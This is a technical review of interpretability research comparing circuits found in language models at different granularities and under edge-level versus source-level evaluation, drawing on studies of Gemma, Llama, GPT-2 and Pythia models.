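Suppose an MLP block has 1,000 neurons, and each addition problem depends on 20 of them. Two are the same for every problem, and the other 18 vary with the numbers. Each science question depends on 20 different neurons, two of which are the same for every question.

If the block is treated as one unit, it has a large effect on every prompt in both tasks. It appears in every per-example circuit, so reuse is 100% and the two task circuits are identical. Disabling the block removes both abilities, so the specificity gap is zero. If the neurons are treated as separate units, each task circuit contains only its two constant neurons, so reuse is 2/20, or 10%. Disabling the two addition neurons can ruin addition without affecting the science questions, so the specificity gap is large.

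Llama-3.2-3B has something like this shared block. Its six coarse EAP-IG circuits share three attention heads and 14 MLP blocks, half of the model's MLP blocks. One of the heads attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attend to relevant words or answer labels in several tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks store facts or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use, but they did not analyse what the blocks compute.

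They also split pairs of coarse circuits into shared and unshared units, counting only units that appear in every example. Disabling the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. Disabling the units exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining circuits, disabling the exclusive units damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more.

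These results weaken the common argument that overlap between two tasks' circuits is evidence of a shared algorithm. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the IOI task shares 78% of its circuit's heads with another task in GPT-2 medium, and took this as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. But Li and Subramani find large overlaps even between addition and science questions. They note that this lack of task-specific components could be a real property of the model, since general operations that serve many tasks may help it generalise.

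### Is the size of the units the only difference?

The neuron circuits also differ from the coarse ones in that they contain no attention heads and cover a much smaller part of the model. Another difference is that Li and Subramani set units to zero in their main experiments, which can produce abnormal activations.

Li and Subramani repeated the tests with average activations from the corrupted prompts instead of zeros. The gap remained near zero for coarse EAP-IG circuits and grew for neuron circuits, so zeroing does not explain the contrast. They did not test ordinary activation patching, which uses the activations from each example's own corrupted prompt.

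The missing heads cannot explain it in the Gemma models either. MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the units in those models' coarse EAP-IG circuits, so the experiment mostly compares MLP blocks with the neurons inside them. The gaps are 0.4 and 1.1 points for the coarse circuits, and 26.0 and 31.4 points for the neuron circuits. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads make up 51% to 74% of the coarse circuits, so circuits that combine heads with single neurons would be a fairer comparison, but Li and Subramani did not test any.

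The amount of the model removed is a more serious problem. A coarse EAP-IG circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Disabling it switches off roughly 200,000 neurons, about 90 times the 2,242 in an average neuron circuit. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks probably fails at every task, so the specificity gap would be close to zero whichever blocks remain. Su and colleagues found a similar saturation when they removed several critical layers.

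Some evidence suggests that a circuit's size affects its specificity. RelP's coarse circuits for Gemma 2 2B contain only about 4 to 11 MLP blocks and have a specificity gap of 13.1 points, even though they are built from the same units as EAP-IG's. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of heads and blocks, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Enlarging the neuron circuits from 10% to 30% of neurons lowered their gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP.

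Neuron circuits also vary in size. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG selects about 170 neurons for the hard part of ARC and about 6,900 for CopyColors. The necessity test uses random sets of matching size, but the specificity gap compares circuits of different sizes. The size difference strengthens the result for hard ARC, because removing its own circuit does more damage than removing other circuits that are about 15 times as large on average. For CopyColors, part of the gap may reflect the larger number of neurons removed.

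A cleaner test would divide the selected MLP blocks into smaller and smaller random groups of neurons, remove the same total number of neurons each time, and measure how the gap changes.

### What the reuse figures depend on

Reuse can also be high when EAP-IG doesn't consistently select the same blocks. Suppose each example's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained 22 MLP blocks picked at random from the 26, plus two random heads. Each block would appear in about 85% of examples, so all 26 would enter the task circuit and reuse would be 22/24, or 92%. Measured reuse for this model is 91% to 100%, which shows that EAP-IG consistently selects MLP blocks over heads but is weak evidence that it favors particular blocks.

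The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is better. About 29 of its 672 attention heads appear in at least half of the addition circuits. If the heads in each circuit were chosen at random, even one would almost never appear that often.

Measured reuse may be too low for neurons because the per-example circuits are so large. The top 10% contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, counting a neuron separately at each token position. They averaged the scores over examples before selecting neurons, and their sentences followed a few fixed templates. If most of a 23,000-neuron list contributes almost nothing, its lower ranks can vary between examples and keep measured reuse low even if the most important neurons are always the same. Reducing the list to the top 1% did not raise neuron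 reuse to the level of coarse circuits, but this still leaves more than 2,000 neurons per example.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream after each layer. These features can therefore also represent information from attention heads.

| Units in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Mean reuse | Specificity gap (% of original accuracy) |
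|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91% to 100%, depending on task | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3 |

The features behave much like neurons. Most of their advantage in reuse comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% to 41%. Their circuits are smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Larger autoencoders did not improve reuse on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them.

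The IOI results show that a circuit limited to recurring units can miss features the task depends on. Disabling the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%. Disabling each example's own top 10% of features instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ between examples. They did not test whether clusters of features with the same role, such as supernodes, recur more often than single features.

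### Learning masks for blocks, heads and neurons together

One experiment can use units of several sizes. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) give a separate mask to every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron in GPT-2 small, about 55,000 masks in total. The masks mix clean and corrupted activations as in Yan and colleagues' search, but here a mask value of 1 keeps the clean activation and 0 (a closed mask) uses the corrupted one.

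The search has three steps:

1. Adjust all the masks by gradient descent. The training objective rewards output probabilities close to those of the intact model, a correct answer whose logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a set margin, and as many closed masks as possible.
2. Round every mask to 0 or 1.
3. If the mask of a block or head is 0, set the masks of everything inside it to 0 as well.

Haider and colleagues scale the reward for closing masks separately at each level, so that the neurons do not dominate it.

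They tested GPT-2 small on IOI, on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and on completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. They also counted the neurons kept in each layer, which shows how many neurons inside the retained MLP blocks were unnecessary.

| Task | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP blocks kept (of 12) | Neurons in kept blocks | Unnecessary neurons among these | Accuracy |
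|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 | 6 | 18,432 | 8,697 (47%) | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | 32 | 3 | 9,216 | 5,925 (64%) | 98.4% |
| Later year | 9 | 6 | 18,432 | 15,066 (82%) | 99.2% |

A search that could only keep or remove whole MLP blocks would count all of these neurons as part of the circuit. For the year task, more than four fifths of them can take their values from the corrupted prompt while the circuit still gives the right answer.

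These "unnecessary" neurons may still contribute to the intact model's computation. Some may be redundant with neurons that the search kept, and others may cancel each other out. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not show how the retained parts interact.

The IOI circuit may be a part of the network that can do the task without being the mechanism the intact model normally uses. It contains no attention heads from layer 8, although L8H6 had the largest effect of any head when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched them one at a time. It also excludes all heads in layer 11, including the negative name mover L11H10. The circuit's logit difference is 5.01, above the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in the intact model. The prompts differ, but the training objective also favours circuits that drop heads opposing the correct answer. Haider and colleagues argue that corrupted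 activations are less likely than zeros to produce a circuit that departs from the normal mechanism, because they push the output towards a wrong answer.

The rule about closed blocks can also affect which units appear important. While a block's mask is almost closed, changing a mask inside it barely affects the output, so the search may discard useful neurons along with the rest of the block.

The results for GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, suggest that the search does not always narrow its selection to smaller units. On the year task, it removed attention from all but four layers. In those four, it kept all 25 heads and at least 97% of the attention neurons. Haider and colleagues see this as evidence that a few specialised layers do the task. But nine heads were enough in GPT-2 small, so the search in the larger model may have stopped after selecting whole blocks.

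On GPT-2 small, the method took about six minutes and 6.3 GB of memory. An earlier method that learns masks for connections took 46 minutes and 33.4 GB.

### The same share of heads and neurons in CircuitKIT

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a software library that can search for circuits made of whole components or of neurons. The paper compares the two levels on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the highest-scoring 70% of units at each level. EAP in the table is the version of EAP-IG that uses a single gradient.

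| Units | Method | Units kept | Score, rest corrupted | Score, rest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 371 of 528 | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP | 371 of 528 | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| Neurons | EAP | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.893 | −0.350 |

A score of 1 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the intact model on clean prompts, and 0 means its logit difference is no better than the intact model's on corrupted prompts. With EAP-IG, both circuits pass the milder test but lose most of their performance when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. The neuron circuit from EAP scores below 0 and gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

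Any set of whole heads and blocks is also a set of neurons, so with accurate scores, a search over neurons should do about as well as a coarse search that keeps a similar share of the model, or better. The neuron search probably does worse because of errors in the gradient estimates and interactions that single-neuron scores leave out. Both methods rank units one at a time, and ranking a million small units gives these errors more chances to accumulate.

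The word "neuron" also has a broader meaning here than in Li and Subramani's experiments. It covers the 131,072 internal neurons of the model's 16 MLP blocks (8,192 per block) and the 1,048,576 output coordinates of its 512 heads (2,048 per head). Almost 90% of the "neurons" are therefore coordinates of a component's output. When Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of unit in MLP blocks, output coordinates gave much larger circuits than internal neurons. Seth and colleagues compared whole components with neurons on one task with one random seed, and did not measure reuse across examples or specificity at either level.

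## Keeping all of a component's connections or only the selected ones

A circuit can consist of selected connections as well as selected components. A connection, or edge, carries one component's output to one later component. Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks but 80,581 connections. An experimenter can patch each connection separately because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. Edge patching replaces one term of that sum for one receiving component, while the other components still receive the original value.

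To test a circuit of connections, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and patches what lies outside the circuit. There are two ways to do this:

- Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the discovery method selected. All others carry values from the corrupted prompt.
- Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of a component if the method selected at least one of them.

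Source-level evaluation groups connections by the component they start from. Pythia-1.4B has 409 such groups: one for each attention head, one for each MLP block, and one for the input embeddings. A group contains 197 connections on average, and selecting any one connection keeps every connection in its group.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by patching whole heads. They also compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same patching method, although the method can heavily affect a circuit's score.

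### A spare route

Suppose a model answers correctly only if the output receives signals from both components A and B. B works only if it receives A's signal, either directly or through a third component, M.

Many discovery methods patch one connection at a time and permanently drop it if the output barely changes. Either route into B can be dropped while the other is intact, but the remaining route then becomes essential. Small differences in the measured effects can therefore lead two searches to find different circuits.

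| Connection | First circuit | Second circuit | Shared connections, edge level | Shared connections, source level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input → A | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| A → output | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| A → B | kept | – | – | kept |
| A → M | – | kept | – | kept |
| M → B | – | kept | – | – |
| B → output | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Correct answer | yes | yes | no | yes |

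The connections that the two circuits share contain no route into B, so they fail the test at edge level. They pass at source level because A has another selected connection, which makes the test restore A → B as well. An experimenter could correctly conclude that A and B are enough for the task, but not that the shared connections are enough.

Removing A → B doesn't harm the full model but breaks the first circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports a milder version in real circuits, where removing some connections doesn't affect the full model but slightly changes the circuit's output. This is probably because the circuits leave out backup components.

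### Copying words of different frequencies

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five words.

Four conditions each drew the words from a different frequency band, based on how often they occur in the training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands, drawing common words more often. The researchers used ACDC, which drops connections one by one, to search for circuits three times per condition in each of five Pythia models. Each search used new words and prompts, and the searches produced 75 circuits in total.

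Circuits for different word-frequency conditions overlapped almost as much as circuits for the same condition, so their low overlap is weak evidence that they are specialised by word frequency. The overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, averaged 0.37 for different conditions and was 0.39 for two circuits for the same condition. The circuits also differed in size. In Pythia-1.4B, those for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

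The table gives average accuracy. The strict core contains the connections selected in all five conditions.

| Model | Whole circuit, edge level | Strict core, edge level | Strict core, source level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 41.7% | 29.5% | 51.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.2% | 61.8% | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.4% | 51.4% | 98.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 93.1% | 41.7% | 99.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 87.9% | 12.4% | 97.4% |

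The gap between the two tests reaches 85 percentage points for the strict core in Pythia-1.4B, so a source-level test can miss a serious lack of connections. This does not mean that published circuits are overrated by 85 points. Whole circuits in that model already score 87.9% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise their accuracy by at most about 12 points.

The test is so permissive because a few connections can involve many components. Circuits in Pythia-1.4B keep only 2.8% of the connections on average but use 44% of the heads. The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced the patched values with zeros. In the three largest models, accuracy was 35% to 90% at source level and at most 0.5% at edge level.

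### Different circuits with the same function

At edge level, the circuits averaged only two to three points higher on their own condition than on the others. In repeated searches on Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for a condition, yet each circuit did about as well on the other searches' test prompts as on its own.

Although the average difference is small, circuits transferred worse in one direction than in the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two higher-frequency bands scored 71.7% on words from the two lower ones, compared with an average of 82.9% for the lower bands' own circuits. Circuits from the lower bands scored no lower on higher-frequency words than the higher bands' own circuits did. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the larger low-frequency circuits contain most of the connections in the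 high-frequency ones. The circuits are therefore not fully interchangeable, even if they use the same mechanism.

The strict core is incomplete, but a majority core, made up of connections selected in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of the whole circuits' accuracy in all models above 70M parameters. Spare routes like the one in the example may explain the difference. If five searches each pick one of two routes into B, at least three must pick the same one, so the majority core always contains a complete route, while the strict core contains one only if all five searches pick the same route.

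Another test added connections to the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, adding connections from one condition's circuit raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that condition and by 73.3 points, or 97% as much, on the others. In the smallest model, the gain on the other conditions was 81% as large as the gain on the circuit's own condition. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most three points.

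Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as found in only one condition. But in every model, the gain on the circuit's own condition equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so they probably added all of the circuit's connections outside the core, including those shared with some other conditions. This would also explain their finding elsewhere that connections unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The test is still good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about the unique connections.

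They also tested the full model, without using any circuit, by replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. At the best layer, the four larger models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better. The best layers were late, from layer 13 of 16 in Pythia-1B to layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the swaps are weak evidence about whether earlier steps differ.

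### The positive control and a second task

Similar results across conditions would mean little if the method could not detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not recall, while disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers then searched these six models for circuits in the same way as before:

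- Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules. Circuit size alone would give about 0.14.
- Circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule and 57.7% on the other. Choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give 50%.
- Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. But disabling whole groups of components had already revealed this difference. A harder control would use two mechanisms that share the same heads but connect them differently.

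The second task was subject–verb agreement, where after "The curtains near the scaffold", for instance, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The main comparison used three frequency bands with matched word lengths. Circuits from different bands again differed in their connections but transferred well, and majority cores recovered an average of 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. Only Pythia-410M's circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own frequency band, at 1.9 points.

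Low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the explanation based on circuit size. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not run source-level tests on this task, so the replication does not show how much such tests would inflate accuracy there.

### Causal emergence and the case for coarse descriptions

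If the selected connections vary from one search to the next, a description of whole components may be more informative. The theory of causal emergence (Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi, 2013) gives a general argument for this. It compares descriptions by their effective information, which measures how reliably and distinctly a system's states determine its next state. To calculate it, a researcher sets the system to each state equally often and finds how many bits of information the next state gives about the state that was set.

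Suppose a system has four states. The first three always lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. The next state is state 1 three quarters of the time, so the effective information is 0.81 bits. If the researcher merges the first three states, each of the two remaining states leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) attributes gains like this to degeneracy, where several states have the same effect. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) compares the gain to how a code can reduce noise in a message. In the four-state example, the gain depends on setting the two states left after merging equally often, although one of them stands for three of the original states.

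The copying circuits are similarly degenerate, in that different sets of connections do the same job. Their components are also more stable than their connections. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27% of the connections in an average circuit appear in all five conditions. But across the five models, the components linked by the strict core make up 48% to 91% of the circuits' components. In Pythia-1.4B, they include all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the word the model has to copy. The finding that these heads copy the word is therefore more reproducible than any one list of connections.

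Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge the parallel but respond that, while losing detail helps find the level with the strongest causal relationships, someone evaluating a circuit needs that detail to tell whether the circuit is unique or one of many that work. They recommend edge-level accuracy as the main measure and treat source-level accuracy as an upper limit.

This is a good answer if the claim concerns connections. There is also a problem with using causal emergence to defend source-level scores. In *When the map is better than the territory*, a coarse intervention is the average of all the fine interventions it covers, whereas source-level evaluation uses only the one that keeps every connection of the selected sources. In the spare-route example, seven sets of connections have input, A and B as their sources, and only two give the correct answer. The average success rate is therefore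 29%, while source-level evaluation gives 100%.

Causal emergence does not support every coarse description either. In an example in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), one coarse description raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, while another lowers it to 0.18. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the choice of description as part of the theory. A usable coarse state must predict the system's later coarse states and be a good substitute for the fine states it covers. The list of sources in Pythia-1.4B's strict core does not meet the second condition, because the same sources give an accuracy of 12.4% or 97.4% depending on which of their connections remain. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not calculate effective information for their circuits.

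### Questions for each level

Source-level evaluation suits questions about whole components, such as which heads an engineer can remove or whether two tasks need the same heads. It can even give the right answer about specialisation. At source level, the strict core nearly matches or exceeds the full model's accuracy in all five models, which also suggests that the conditions share a mechanism, although Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that source-level evaluation hides the absence of specialisation. It does hide that the shared connections are not enough on their own and that several different sets of connections could complete them.

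Claims about routes, such as "A passes its signal to B through M", require edge-level evaluation. Passing the test shows that a route is sufficient, but not that the intact model relies on it more than on a spare one. Removing the circuit does not show this either. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 copying circuits, but alternative routes may share connections with the ones removed. In the example, removing the first circuit also removes B → output, which is part of the second circuit.

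The choice between routes is arbitrary partly because the search is for a small circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that many circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour, but a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique. In the example, a complete circuit would keep both routes into B. To find alternative routes, researchers can repeat the search and examine every connection selected in any run, including those selected only once.

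A single connection is also a group, because it carries a whole vector at every token position. ACDC keeps or drops the connection at all positions together, so it cannot detect when two conditions use the same connection at different positions. When Bayat Makou and colleagues estimated effects separately for each position and then added them together, 7% to 13% of the effects' total size cancelled out. The spread of effects across positions also differed slightly more between frequency bands than between repeated searches in the same band. The researchers did not search for circuits with separate connections at each position, so they could not test whether these differences matter for the task.
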